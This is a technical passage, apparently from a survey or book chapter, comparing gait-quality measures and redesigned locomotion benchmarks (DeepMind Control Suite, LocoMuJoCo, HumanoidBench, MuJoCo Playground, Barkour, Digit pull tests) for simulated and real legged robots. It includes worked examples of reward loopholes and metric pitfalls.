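6. Have several people judge each pair, allow them to answer "tie" or "can't tell", and publish their agreement along with their preferences.

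*RobotArena ∞* (2025), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, has raters watch two policies attempt the same task and describe what each robot did before choosing the better one. The first ten pairs have known answers, and anyone who gets fewer than eight right can't continue. For locomotion, the known pairs could include a humanoid that vibrates in place and one that slides without lifting its feet, to check that raters notice these faults.

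Rollout videos need an overlay for forces and torques, since no rater can see them. The engine computes both at every step, so the software could draw contact forces as arrows at the feet, colour each joint by its torque, and flag any frame in which a foot sinks too far into the floor. A plot of the motor commands at every control step, placed beside the video, would show vibrations that the frame rate is too low to capture. The display could also give a number for the hip-gliding humanoid's friction, which viewers could compare with that of a real floor.

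## Measuring gait quality alongside return

Besides drawing forces and torques on a video, researchers can average them over an episode and print the results next to the return. These are the usual measures of gait quality, meaning properties of the motion apart from the reward it earns:

| Measure | Typical formula | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport | $E/(m g d)$ | none |
| Joint acceleration | average size of $\ddot q$ over joints and time | rad/s² |
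| Joint jerk | root mean square of $\dddot q$ | rad/s³ |
| Left-right asymmetry | difference between the two sides' joint angles, divided by a typical angle | none |
| Foot slip | horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground | m/s |
| Peak contact force | $F_{\max}/(m g)$ | body weights |
| Duty factor | share of the time that a foot is on the ground | none |

Here $E$ is the energy the motors supply, $m$ is the body's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $d$ is the distance covered. For each joint, $q$ is the angle, $\ddot q$ is the acceleration, and $\dddot q$ is the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. $F_{\max}$ is the largest force between a foot and the floor.

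Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. *TransCurriculum* (2026), on fast legged locomotion, sums torque times joint speed over the whole run, so energy that a joint absorbs while braking cancels energy that it supplies while pushing. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, count only the energy supplied. If a robot's motors supply 10 joules in a stride and absorb 8, the first method gives 2 joules and the second gives 10, which is how much the robot must draw from its power source if it can't store braking energy.

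Asymmetry also has several versions. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, compare the largest and smallest angles that the left and right joints reach:

$$\text{SI} = \frac{2\left(\lvert \phi_{\max}^{L} - \phi_{\max}^{R}\rvert + \lvert \phi_{\min}^{L} - \phi_{\min}^{R}\rvert\right)}{\text{sum of the sizes of the same four angles in people}}$$

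Suppose a robot's left hip swings between −10 and 30 degrees, its right hip between −12 and 26, and both hips of a typical person between −10 and 30. The index is 2 × (4 + 2)/80 = 0.15. A score of 0 means both sides reach the same angles, but legs that swing together in a hop also score 0. *Coordinated Humanoid Robot Locomotion with Symmetry Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2025) compares each joint's command with the opposite joint's command half a stride later, which also checks timing.

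Measuring the duty factor would expose some of the strangest gaits. A cheetah on its back, or the humanoid that pushed itself along on its hips, has a duty factor near zero for every foot.

Foot contacts can also show whether a robot moves as intended, if someone specified the footfalls in advance. *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (2025) measures how often a foot is on the ground when it should be in the air, or the reverse. If one of four feet is wrong a tenth of the time and the others are always right, the mismatch is 0.025. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) measures the share of planned ground time during which the foot touches the terrain.

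### Two cheetahs with the same return

Suppose two HalfCheetahs both cover 247 metres in 50 seconds and have the same return as the invented runner, 4,638. The first cheetah's motors supply 500 watts on average, or 25,000 joules over the episode. The second takes short, quick steps. Its motors apply the same torques, but its joints turn three times as fast, so the motors supply 75,000 joules. Cost of transport is this energy divided by weight times distance. Each cheetah has a mass of 14 kilograms, so weight times distance is 14 × 9.81 × 247, or about 33,900 joules, and the cost of transport is 0.74 for the first cheetah and 2.21 for the second.

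HalfCheetah's effort penalty depends only on torque, whereas mechanical power is torque times joint speed. Two gaits can therefore earn the same return while using different amounts of mechanical power. For example, a motor that holds a leg rigid at full torque incurs the full penalty but does no mechanical work.

### One quadruped, several gaits

Margolis and Agrawal showed that a good score on flat ground can leave much about a policy's behavior undetermined. They trained a policy for the Unitree Go1 in Isaac Gym, on flat ground only. The policy receives the commanded velocity and eight numbers that describe the gait, such as step frequency, body height, stance width and how high the feet swing. An operator can use these numbers to select a trot (diagonal legs move together), a pace (legs on the same side), a bound (front legs, then back legs) or a pronk (all four at once). They trained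 a second policy without the gait terms, and it developed its own gait.

On the real robot, a gait with a high step frequency could sprint on slippery ground, while one with a low frequency failed. Stairs required the low frequency and a high foot swing. A wide stance with a low swing kept the robot upright when someone shoved its legs, but the gait that could sprint on slippery ground failed this test. Margolis and Agrawal show these comparisons in photographs and give no success counts.

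The figures below come from their simulations, on terrain with platforms up to 16 centimetres high. Survival is the average time before the episode ended, as a share of the full 10 seconds. The speed score is the reward earned for following forward and sideways speed commands, as a share of the maximum. The cost of transport assumes a 12-kilogram robot.

| Gait | Speed score, flat ground | Power at 2 m/s, flat ground | Cost of transport at 2 m/s | Survival on platforms |
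|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 53 W | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Pace | 0.91 | 55 W | 0.23 | 0.87 |
| Policy's own gait | 0.96 | 64 W | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 68 W | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Bound | 0.88 | 78 W | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Every gait survived the full episode on flat ground. The unconstrained policy had the best speed score there, so someone who saw only that score would have picked it, although trotting and pacing lasted longer on the platforms. The rank correlation between flat-ground speed score and platform survival is only about 0.4. Power use on flat ground was a much better predictor of platform survival. Gaits that used less power survived longer, and the two rankings match exactly except for the tie at the bottom.

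Five gaits are not much evidence, though. A random order would match this well about one time in 60, and the last three survival figures are too close to separate with only three training runs. Low power also didn't predict every result. Pronking was among the gaits that used the most power, but it followed speed commands best on the platforms.

### Changing the effort and balance terms

Jackson and Channon, in *Neuroevolution of Humanoids that Walk Further and Faster with Robust Gaits*, put gait properties into the training objective. They trained Gym's Humanoid with an evolution strategy, using 20 runs for each version of the reward. With the standard reward, many of the humanoids shuffled along with small movements of their feet. Jackson and Channon then tried two changes:

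- They cut the effort penalty to a quarter from the middle of the episode onward.
- They ended the episode if the torso's centre of mass left a circle around the midpoint between the feet. The circle's radius was 0.75 times the distance from the midpoint to either foot.

Each change alone more than doubled the median speed and distance. The typical humanoid already earned the full survival bonus under the standard reward, so doubling a slow walker's speed would raise its return by a much smaller percentage than its distance.

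Using both changes together brought no significant further gain in undisturbed episodes. But when Jackson and Channon added moderate random noise to the motor commands, the humanoids trained with both changes had two to five times the median speed, distance and episode length of the others. This difference had not shown up in speed or distance without the noise, so extra measurements don't replace a stress test.

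The more robust gaits still looked odd. Some of these humanoids shuffled with their legs wide apart, and others dragged one leg. The study also doesn't support the idea that efficient gaits are robust, because one of the two helpful changes lowered the penalty for wasted effort. Jackson and Channon expected this change to produce less efficient walkers, but they didn't measure the cost of transport.

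### Walking with muscles

Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, obtained more natural gaits from simulated human bodies with 18 to 90 muscles in place of motors. Their reward has three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} - c_{\text{effort}} - c_{\text{pain}}$$

The first term rises until the body walks at 1.2 metres per second, then stays constant. The second penalizes muscle activity, abrupt changes in muscle signals and the use of many muscles at once. "Pain" means pushing a joint past its limit or putting more than 1.2 times the body's weight on one foot. The policies never trained on recordings of people, but the researchers used such recordings to choose each term's weight.

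They measured naturalness as the share of the stride in which the average simulated motion lay within one standard deviation of human data. They then tested the policies on ten one-metre tiles with random slopes of up to 5 degrees, after training on flat ground only. For comparison, they included a controller built from simple reflexes:

| Body | Controller | Match with human data | Distance on rough ground |
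|---|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles, in a vertical plane | reflexes | 0.68 | 2.46 m |
| 18 muscles, in a vertical plane | learned | 0.67 | 10.42 m |
| 22 muscles, in three dimensions | learned | 0.73 | 5.60 m |
| 90 muscles, in three dimensions | learned | 0.50 | 10.59 m |

One reward can therefore produce walking that is both fairly natural and robust, but naturalness is poor evidence of robustness. On the simplest body, the two controllers matched human data equally well, but one walked four times as far as the other. The 90-muscle body matched human data worst of those in the table but went furthest. The comparison between bodies is rough, and the researchers chose the most human-like learned policy for each body, so the table doesn't show how naturalness and robustness vary among ordinary policies.

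Schumacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Systems*, later applied the idea to a quadruped robot. In simulation, giving the robot motors that imitate muscles led to smoother and more natural motion. When a real quadruped's motors ran the same imitation, the learned behaviour also transferred better. In other simulated tasks, ideal torque motors could still perform best under precise conditions, but the muscle-like motors were more robust.

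### Who has asked for these numbers

Most calls to report more than the return come from people who work on robots. *SkillBlender* (2025), a benchmark for humanoids, calls for a comprehensive evaluation "rather than relying solely on task return comparisons", and reports torso tilt, body height, torque and power alongside the task error. Feng and colleagues criticize the "lack of quantitative evaluation standards for robotic gait", which they say leaves engineers to tune rewards by experience. *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025), a survey, recommends more standardized metrics for tasks that combine walking with handling objects, ideally shared by simulators and physical test sites.

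Nobody seems to have counted how many papers report gait measures alongside the return. Recent papers on legged locomotion often do, but they choose different measures. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) uses the cost of transport as its main measure of economy. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) reports left-right symmetry and how closely each stride repeats the last. *ROOT* (2026) reports seven measures of contact, joint motion and rhythm for a real robot.

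A standards study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) found no published standard test methods specific to humanoids. It suggested a walking test that records speed, variation in step length and height, stumbles and falls, and energy consumption. It also called for stability measures that are repeatable, robust and accurate enough without very expensive equipment.

In July 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) approved ISO 18646-5, a standard for evaluating the locomotion of legged robots. According to ISO's summary of the final draft, the standard covers robots with two, four or more legs but doesn't specify which kinds of performance to test on a given robot. Two manufacturers could therefore follow it and still publish results that can't be compared. ASTM, another standards organization, started work on push tests with *New Test Methods for Disturbance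 Rejection Testing of Legged Robots* (2023) because no standard existed. In September 2025, ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* still listed that project as a proposal and had no active standards.

### Natural and competent gaits

One objection to measuring gait quality is that a robot need not move like an animal if it isn't built like one. No animal's gait can serve as a model for MiNI-Q, the small quadruped whose legs rotate all the way around. There may be good reasons for even a humanoid to walk differently from a person.

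Feng and colleagues compared the gait of a Unitree G1 under its manufacturer's controller with data from 22 people, at 28 speeds from 0.5 to 1.85 metres per second. The robot's gait looked human, but its knees used substantially more torque and power than human knees. At low speeds, its ankle motion also lacked a peak that appears in people at every speed. Yet the G1 held each speed for at least 25 seconds. The differences might be wasteful, or they might suit a body with different feet and motors. We can't tell which from how closely the robot's gait resembles a person's.

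The best reply is to drop resemblance as a criterion and keep physical quantities such as energy per distance and hard impacts, which matter to any machine with a battery and joints that wear out. However, *ROOT* points out that a higher or lower step frequency alone is not evidence of a better gait, and that joint speeds don't establish energy efficiency without measurements of torque or power.

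### When a gait measure becomes a target

Any of these measures can stop being useful once researchers train policies to optimize it. Without the pain term, the muscle-driven bodies could save effort by forcing the knee past its limit, which keeps the leg straight with little muscle activity. In *PhySA*, the study of smoothness in humanoids, training lowered joint acceleration partly by concentrating movement in a few joints and holding the others nearly still. Two hip joints accounted for 95% of the saving in power, while overall torque rose by 6%.

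Standing still does even better on most measures, with almost no jerk or slip and perfect symmetry. The cost of transport penalizes it, however, because the distance in the denominator is almost zero.

Reporting several measures separately, rather than as one combined score, makes such tricks easier to notice. Feng and colleagues' overall index gives equal weight to symmetry and human-likeness, so a gait that becomes less human-like can keep the same score by becoming more symmetrical. It also helps to leave some measures out of both the reward and policy selection.

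The choice of episodes can also distort the results. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* calculates its gait measures only for robots that reach the end of the terrain. This keeps the motion of fallen robots out of the average, but a policy that falls in 90% of its runs would have its gait judged on the other 10%. The paper also reports the success rate, which readers need to interpret the gait measures.

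### Comparing engines and robots

Joint acceleration and jerk are the hardest to compare, partly because they depend so heavily on the engine's time step, as in *PhySA*. Measurements on a robot have a further problem, because software often has to estimate acceleration from successive joint angles:

$$\ddot q_t \approx \frac{q_{t+1} - 2q_t + q_{t-1}}{h^2}$$

Here $h$ is the time between samples. If each angle can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, the acceleration can be off by up to $4\varepsilon/h^2$. Jerk requires a fourth angle and can be off by up to $8\varepsilon/h^3$. With an angle error of 0.001 radians and 200 samples per second, the maximum errors are 160 rad/s² for acceleration and 64,000 rad/s³ for jerk. Doubling the sampling rate multiplies them by 4 and 8, so faster sampling can make the same gait look rougher.

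Peak contact force depends on how abruptly the physics engine stops a foot. A 1-kilogram foot that lands at 1 metre per second has to lose 1 newton-second of momentum. Stopping it within 1 millisecond takes an average force of 1,000 newtons, while letting it sink into the floor for 10 milliseconds takes 100. The total impulse is the same in both cases, so it is a better basis for comparison than the peak force.

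Some scores depend on the choice of units. *ROOT* defines contact smoothness as $1/(1+\bar s_F)$, where $\bar s_F$ is the average rate at which the foot-force signal changes. A rate of 1 newton per millisecond gives 0.5, but the same rate written as 1,000 newtons per second gives about 0.001.

The cost of transport is more reliable. It has no unit, and a brief spike in force usually adds little to the total energy. But comparisons require matching speeds and energy formulas. The Go1 used 9 watts just to trot on the spot, so the ratio grows without limit as speed approaches zero. Akki and Chen's learned Go1 policy had a cost of transport of 1.77, about eight times the trot's figure in the table above, but the policy, speed and physics engine all differed, and the energy formula may have too. On hardware, battery measurements also include the heat from motors that hold a load without moving.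 This heat is missing when power is calculated as torque times speed, because the speed is zero.

These are reasonable conditions for comparing each measure, from the most portable to the least:

| Measure | Between engines | Between robots |
|---|---|---|
| Duty factor | with the same force threshold for contact | yes, but the best value depends on the body and gait |
| Cost of transport | at the same speed, with the same energy formula | yes, with mechanical and battery energy kept apart |
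| Left-right asymmetry | with the same formula | only if both bodies have matching left and right sides |
| Foot slip | with closely matched friction | as distance slipped per metre travelled, on similar floors |
| Peak contact force | after the same filtering | in body weights, after the same filtering |
| Joint acceleration and jerk | with matched time steps and sampling | rarely |

The first two would be easy to add to a table of Gym returns. They are enough to identify a HalfCheetah that slides on its back and a Humanoid that gets its 5,000 points by standing still.

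## Benchmarks redesigned to resist exploitation

Extra measures can expose a bad gait on an old benchmark, but they don't change its tasks or rewards. Since 2018 several groups have instead built new benchmarks, each meant to fix some fault in the older ones. Most groups described their changes in detail, but fewer checked whether the changes had fixed the fault.

### Bounded rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite

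Tassa and colleagues, who designed the DeepMind suite, worried that the simulated physics would become unstable and that learning algorithms would solve tasks by what they called cheats. They cite Sims' Law, an observation from 1994 that learners will inevitably find and exploit any bug that leaks energy into a simulation, even a rounding error. An earlier benchmark used Atari games that people had tested for more than ten person-years, but people can't test a simulated cheetah by playing it because they can't control its six motors by hand.

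The designers tested each task by running several learning algorithms on it. They revised the task until they judged the physics stable and non-exploitable, and until at least one algorithm solved it correctly. They put tasks that no algorithm solved in a separate set. This procedure was sensible, but it could find only the exploits that algorithms of that time could find, and the designers themselves decided when a task was good enough.

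*DeepMind Control Suite* also changed the reward. Most of its rewards use a function called *tolerance*, which gives 1 while a quantity such as torso height is in its target range and falls smoothly as the quantity moves away. A task with several such terms can average or multiply them, and the result stays between 0 and 1 either way. The choice matters a lot because a body that stands perfectly upright (1) without moving (0) scores 0.5 if the terms are averaged and 0 if they are multiplied.

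The designers wanted to prevent memorized solutions, so they varied the starting states and let episodes continue after the body falls. The hopper, for example, starts in a random configuration. Rajeswaran and colleagues had found that Gym's walker never had to learn to get up, and these two changes address that fault.

The ceiling of 1,000 also makes scores easier to read. In 2018, an algorithm called D4PG averaged 983 on the walker's walking task after 100 million steps but only 464 on the humanoid's running task, which left clear room for improvement on running. The practical maximum is often below 1,000, because a body earns less reward while it gets up to speed. Even a bounded score means little without the number of training steps. In the 2025 comparison of five algorithms, the best average was 835, and none scored above 425 on hopping, where D4PG had reached 560 after many more training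 steps.

Odd behaviour still occurs in the redesigned benchmarks. Many policies run their motors only at full power, the humanoid can run backwards, and a hopper trained to develop distinct skills can lie on the floor in contorted poses. The cheetah's reward still does not depend on whether the cheetah is on its feet.

### Recorded motion in LocoMuJoCo

A benchmark can specify a gait by providing examples of it. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Zhao and colleagues (2023) criticized Gym and the DeepMind suite as toy tasks with physics tuned to suit reinforcement learning. A set of recorded or generated motions defines each of the 24 tasks in their own benchmark. It uses models of two humanoid robots (Talos and Atlas), the quadruped Unitree A1, and human bodies driven by motors or muscles. Both kinds of human body come in four sizes, from toddler to adult. The researchers recorded people with motion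 capture for the humanoids and human models, and used a planner to generate the quadruped's motions.

The benchmark can vary joint damping, stiffness, rotor inertia and friction. It can also change the weight that Atlas or Talos carries and hide that weight from the policy.

The score in the Talos walking task simply compares the speed of the robot's centre of mass with the speed in the recording. A robot that slid along on its back at the right speed would score well, and the paper says that such rewards aren't useful for training realistic gaits by reinforcement learning. They work here because the algorithm learns from the recordings and the benchmark uses the score only to evaluate the result. Training therefore doesn't directly favour gaits that score well for the wrong reason.

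Al-Hafez and colleagues report that higher scores coincided with better imitation in their experiments, but they give no figures for this. They say that measuring the quality of an imitated gait is an open problem.

*HumanTracker* (2026) addresses that problem with about 153 hours of motion from 24 professional performers and a quality score designed to agree with human judgement. It leaves testing on real robots and using the score as a reward to future work. Using the score as a reward needs some care, given what happened when *PhySA* used a vision-language model's approval as a reward.

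### A humanoid with 61 motors

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaces simplified humanoids with a MuJoCo model of a real robot, the Unitree H1, fitted with two dexterous hands. It has 12 locomotion tasks, such as stairs, hurdles and a maze, and 15 object-handling tasks. Four well-known algorithms trained for about 48 hours each (PPO on only a few tasks), and most results fell below the researchers' threshold for success.

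The low scores on the standard walking task partly reflect how badly the algorithms cope with irrelevant motors. The hands take up 42 of the robot's 61 motor commands, but most of the locomotion tasks barely need hands. When the researchers fixed the hand commands at zero but kept the hands' weight and sensors, the algorithms learned to walk much faster.

Some of the new rewards also bring back an old fault. These are the rewards for walking and for moving through a forest of thin poles:

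$$r_{\text{walk}} = s\,e\,m \qquad\qquad r_{\text{pole}} = c\,(0.5\,s\,e + 0.5\,m)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a fully upright stance, $e$ is an effort factor between 0.8 and 1, and $m$ rises to 1 as the forward speed reaches 1 metre per second. The factor $c$ is 0.1 while the robot touches a pole and 1 otherwise. In the walking task, multiplying by $m$ makes standing still a poor strategy. In the pole task, a robot that stands upright and never moves earns at least 0.4 points per step from the first term alone, or 400 of a possible 1,000 points per episode.

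The reaching task rewards standing even more. It gives 5 points per step for an upright pelvis, the same as the bonus in Gym's Humanoid, so a robot that only stands for 1,000 steps collects about 5,000 points. The maximum is 20 points per step, or 20,000 over the same period, so readers can at least tell that 5,000 is a bad score.

Sferrazza and colleagues also examined how policies failed. In the hurdle task, the robot ran forward at the intended speed but didn't learn to jump. Instead, it found postures that kept it stable when it hit the hurdle. This is a local optimum rather than a successful exploit, since jumping would have earned more, but a learning curve alone wouldn't reveal it. They didn't test any of these policies on a real H1, and they had removed the simulated hands' bulky forearms, so no real robot has exactly the simulated body.

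### Tasks paired with robots

Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) designed the locomotion tasks in *MuJoCo Playground* so that trained policies would transfer to real robots. The tasks cover eight legged robots and use a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors. In most of them, the policy follows changing commands for forward speed, sideways speed and turning. The reward penalizes feet that slide on the ground, abrupt changes in the policy's actions, and energy use, and training randomizes friction, payload, sensor noise and other settings. An episode also ends if the robot turns upside down, a rule that would have stopped the inverted cheetah.

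The total reward also can't fall below zero, so a policy gains nothing by falling early. Without this limit, a poorly trained policy that lost 0.2 points per step would lose 200 points by staying up for 1,000 steps but only 2 by falling after ten, so training would favor falling.

To save computing time, the command-following tasks simulate contacts only at the feet, so one shin can pass through the other. This might open a new loophole, since a policy could in principle learn a gait that no physical robot could perform.

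Apparently this didn't spoil the policies the researchers deployed. Four policies worked on a Unitree Go1, for walking, getting up, and balancing on the front or hind legs. Walking policies also worked on three humanoids, one of which coped with soft and slippery floors. But the evidence for the legged robots consists of descriptions and videos. The paper doesn't report how often they fell, although it gives success rates for robot arms, such as an average of 85.7% over 35 trials at turning a block.

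### An obstacle course for quadrupeds

Scoring the robot itself avoids the question of transfer. The researchers behind *Barkour* adapted the rules of dog agility competitions to a course 5 metres square. A quadruped leaves a table, weaves between poles, climbs over a ramp with 30-degree slopes, jumps a board half a metre long, and gets onto a second table. They wanted a benchmark that was not easily exploitable and that demanded several skills. The score is

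$$R = 1 - 0.01\,\max(t - 10.64,\,0) - 0.1\,n$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $n$ is the number of obstacles that the robot failed or skipped. Only full seconds of lateness count. The time limit comes from a target speed of 1.69 metres per second over a nominal 18 metres.

The researchers trained three policies in Isaac Gym, one for each kind of obstacle, and wrote a program to switch between them. Over 71 runs on the real course, this system's average score was 0.77. It cleared every obstacle in 25 runs, touched the jump board in 40, and fell or tipped over in six. The best run took 20.4 seconds and scored 0.91. A single network that imitated all three policies averaged 0.73.

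The formula can be exploited. A robot that walked straight from one table to the other would skip three obstacles and lose 0.3 points. The tables can't be more than about 7 metres apart, so even at its average speed of 0.74 metres per second, the robot could arrive within the time limit and score 0.70. That is nearly as much as the imitating network earned by attempting the whole course. No policy took the shortcut, because none was trained on this score and the navigation program led the robot to each obstacle. A larger penalty for skipped obstacles would make the shortcut score poorly.

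*Barkour* also includes a check that is rare in this field, in which two small dogs ran the course. Once they knew the route, both finished in about 9 seconds and scored the maximum of 1.0. The benchmark ranks the dogs above a slow robot, as a test of agility should, but it can't rank one dog above the other because every clean run under 10.64 seconds gets the same score.

The course also reveals differences between controllers. One policy trained by reward on all the terrains together got through the poles but failed on the ramp and the jump. When the researchers moved the obstacles, the imitating network still got the robot over the ramp from the opposite end and over the jump in a new place, so its skill didn't depend on one layout.

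### Falling weights and a circle on the floor

An obstacle course with motion capture is expensive. In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) developed tests that need little more than a rope, some weights, magnets and a tape measure. They wanted to replace videos of people shoving robots, because nobody can repeat a shove exactly.

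In the standing test, a weight pulls on a rope tied to the robot at a height of 122 centimetres. A microcontroller releases the weight after a set time, so every pull has a known force and duration. Another test measures the robot's drift and turning error as it turns on the spot inside a circle 2 feet across. A third measures how far the robot walks in 10 seconds at a commanded speed and estimates the energy it uses per metre.

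The paper compares three controllers on Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. One came from the manufacturer, one was trained with a reward that prescribes the timing of each step, and one was trained with the paper's own, less restrictive reward. The first version of that less restrictive reward only rewarded following commands, and the simulated robot hopped on both feet. Adding a reward for moments with one foot on the ground fixed this.

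The tests revealed a weakness that informal trials had missed. The policy trained with the less restrictive reward fell after some sideways pulls but withstood stronger ones, and it failed completely on the hardest backward pull. Its training had included pushes of 200 to 800 newtons, but each lasted only 0.02 seconds, so the strongest delivered 16 newton-seconds of momentum. The test pulls delivered about 16 to 107 newton-seconds.

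Van Marum and colleagues retrained the policy with weaker, longer pushes that resembled the test. The retrained policy passed every test pull, as well as a pull of 258 newtons for half a second, the most their device could deliver. Informal testing had suggested that more varied pushes wouldn't help, so the measurements led to a better design decision.

The perfect result calls for caution because the researchers had tailored the training to the test and made at most five attempts at each pull. A robot that survives all five could still have a failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

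No controller was best on every test. The manufacturer's controller used the least energy per metre, but it drifted by up to 2 metres while turning on the spot for 30 seconds and walked at only 0.74 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. The original learned policy with the less restrictive reward walked at 1.13 metres per second on the robot, although its speed in simulation was slightly below 1. The policy with prescribed step timing walked at 1.04, and its speed changed only a third as much between simulation and the robot.

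### Newer tests

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) shows how to compare training methods on hardware without favouring one of them. It trained policies for the quadruped ANYmal D with three methods and three random seeds per method, then put the final policies on the robot without selecting or adjusting them based on robot tests. In a separate test, policies each made 50 trips up and down a staircase. Their speeds were effectively identical, so a score based on speed would have missed any difference between them, and the main measure was instead how often the lower legs hit something.

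RoboGauge, the set of simulated measures in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, is meant to predict how a controller will perform on a real robot without testing it on one. It first scores the controller in single MuJoCo environments, then raises the difficulty and randomizes the physics, and finally combines the results into one robustness score.

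For humanoids that also handle objects, *LocoManiLab* cites two further benchmarks from 2026. HumanoidArena studies how transfer depends on the low-level controller, and OpenHLM evaluates policies and controllers on hardware. In both, the controller is part of what the score measures, which makes sense given how much the performance of Raffin and colleagues' oscillators depended on their controller.

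### The designs compared

| Benchmark | Engines used for the score | Disturbances | Gait measures | Hardware counterpart | Ceiling | Evidence of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind suite | 1 | varied starting poses | none | none | 1,000 | designers' own checks with learning algorithms |
| LocoMuJoCo | 1 | optional changes in physics, hidden loads | match with recorded speed | none | match with the recording | reported link with imitation quality, no figures |
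| HumanoidBench | 1 | obstacles, an unstable board | posture and effort, inside the reward | none | 1,000 on most locomotion tasks | none from a robot |
| MuJoCo Playground | 1 | rough ground, randomized physics | slip, energy and smoothness, inside the reward | four legged robots | varies by task | seven policies worked on robots, shown on video |
| Barkour | none (real course) | obstacles | none | the test itself | 1.0 | dogs outscored robots |
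| Digit tests | none (real robot) | measured pulls while standing | energy per metre, drift, speed error | the test itself | all pulls survived | found a weakness that retraining removed |

None of the four simulated benchmarks scores a policy in a second physics engine, although multi-engine training has existed since at least 2025. None of the six benchmarks keeps its test conditions secret, so a developer can train for the exact test.

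### What the redesigns cost

The most obvious drawback of testing on physical robots is the time it takes. The *Barkour* team made about 3,600 attempts with two robots, which took 24 hours of continuous operation and covered roughly 60 kilometres. In *MuJoCo Playground*, one graphics processor simulates the same type of robot at about 386,000 steps per second. If one second of robot time is 50 steps, the processor can simulate 24 hours in about 11 seconds.

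Testing on hardware can also damage the robot. Van Marum and colleagues stopped testing a given pull as soon as their Digit fell, to protect it. An experiment damaged the robot shortly before the paper was due, so they have no walking speed or energy figures for their improved controller. Results from one robot may not apply to another of the same model with more worn joints, and a laboratory without a Digit can repeat the procedure but can't compare its results directly with theirs.

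Reference motion has a different drawback, because it narrows what counts as success. A strict measure of resemblance would penalize Tien Kung Omni for running with its hands near its face, even though it won its 400-metre race that way. It would also penalize a quadruped for moving better than the planner that produced its examples. Such a measure is suitable only if the aim is to imitate a particular gait.

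Revising a benchmark makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. *MuJoCo Playground* includes most of the DeepMind suite under the original task names, but Zakka and colleagues changed the solver settings for many tasks, the time step for some, and the number of contacts the engine may consider, so a humanoid score from this version and one from 2018 come from slightly different physics. Task counts can also differ between papers. *TDMPBC* (2025) describes HumanoidBench as 31 tasks, 14 of them locomotion, whereas the original paper has 27 and 12. The two extra locomotion tasks probably come from counting the easy and hard versions of sitting and balancing separately, and an average over 14 tasks isn't comparable with one over 12.

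Leaving a benchmark unchanged also has drawbacks, since known loopholes stay open and developers tune their algorithms to it for years. Designers could number the versions and rerun a few old policies on each new one, which would show how much of a change in scores comes from the revision.

### Which scores predict anything else

The DeepMind suite has some predictive value for claim (d), that an algorithm is a good one. Its average scores put five algorithms in roughly the same order as Gym's did, although the rankings on the two versions of Hopper differed greatly. This shows only that the suite's scores help predict results on another set of MuJoCo tasks, not on robots.

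No published result seems to show that policies with higher scores on any of the four simulated benchmarks also do better on a robot. *MuJoCo Playground* comes closest, because policies trained on its tasks have worked on robots, but the paper doesn't rank several policies for the same task by how well they do on a robot.

*Barkour* and the Digit tests directly measure how a robot behaves on their own tasks, but any conclusion about its behaviour elsewhere is a prediction. Results on the rearranged course are modest evidence that *Barkour* skills carry over to a new layout. The Digit tests apply pulls only while the robot is standing, so a perfect result doesn't establish that it would withstand the same pull in mid-stride.

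Benchmarks for robot arms have better evidence. For example, simulated and real results for picking up objects matched closely in *MolmoSpaces*. Its correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials.

Locomotion researchers could run a similar comparison with fairly little computing time. Zakka and colleagues trained their first Go1 walking policy on flat ground in about five minutes on two consumer graphics cards. At that rate, training twenty policies, including some deliberately mediocre ones, would take less than two hours. They would then have to test all twenty on the robot with measured pulls and timed walks, and publish the two rankings side by side.
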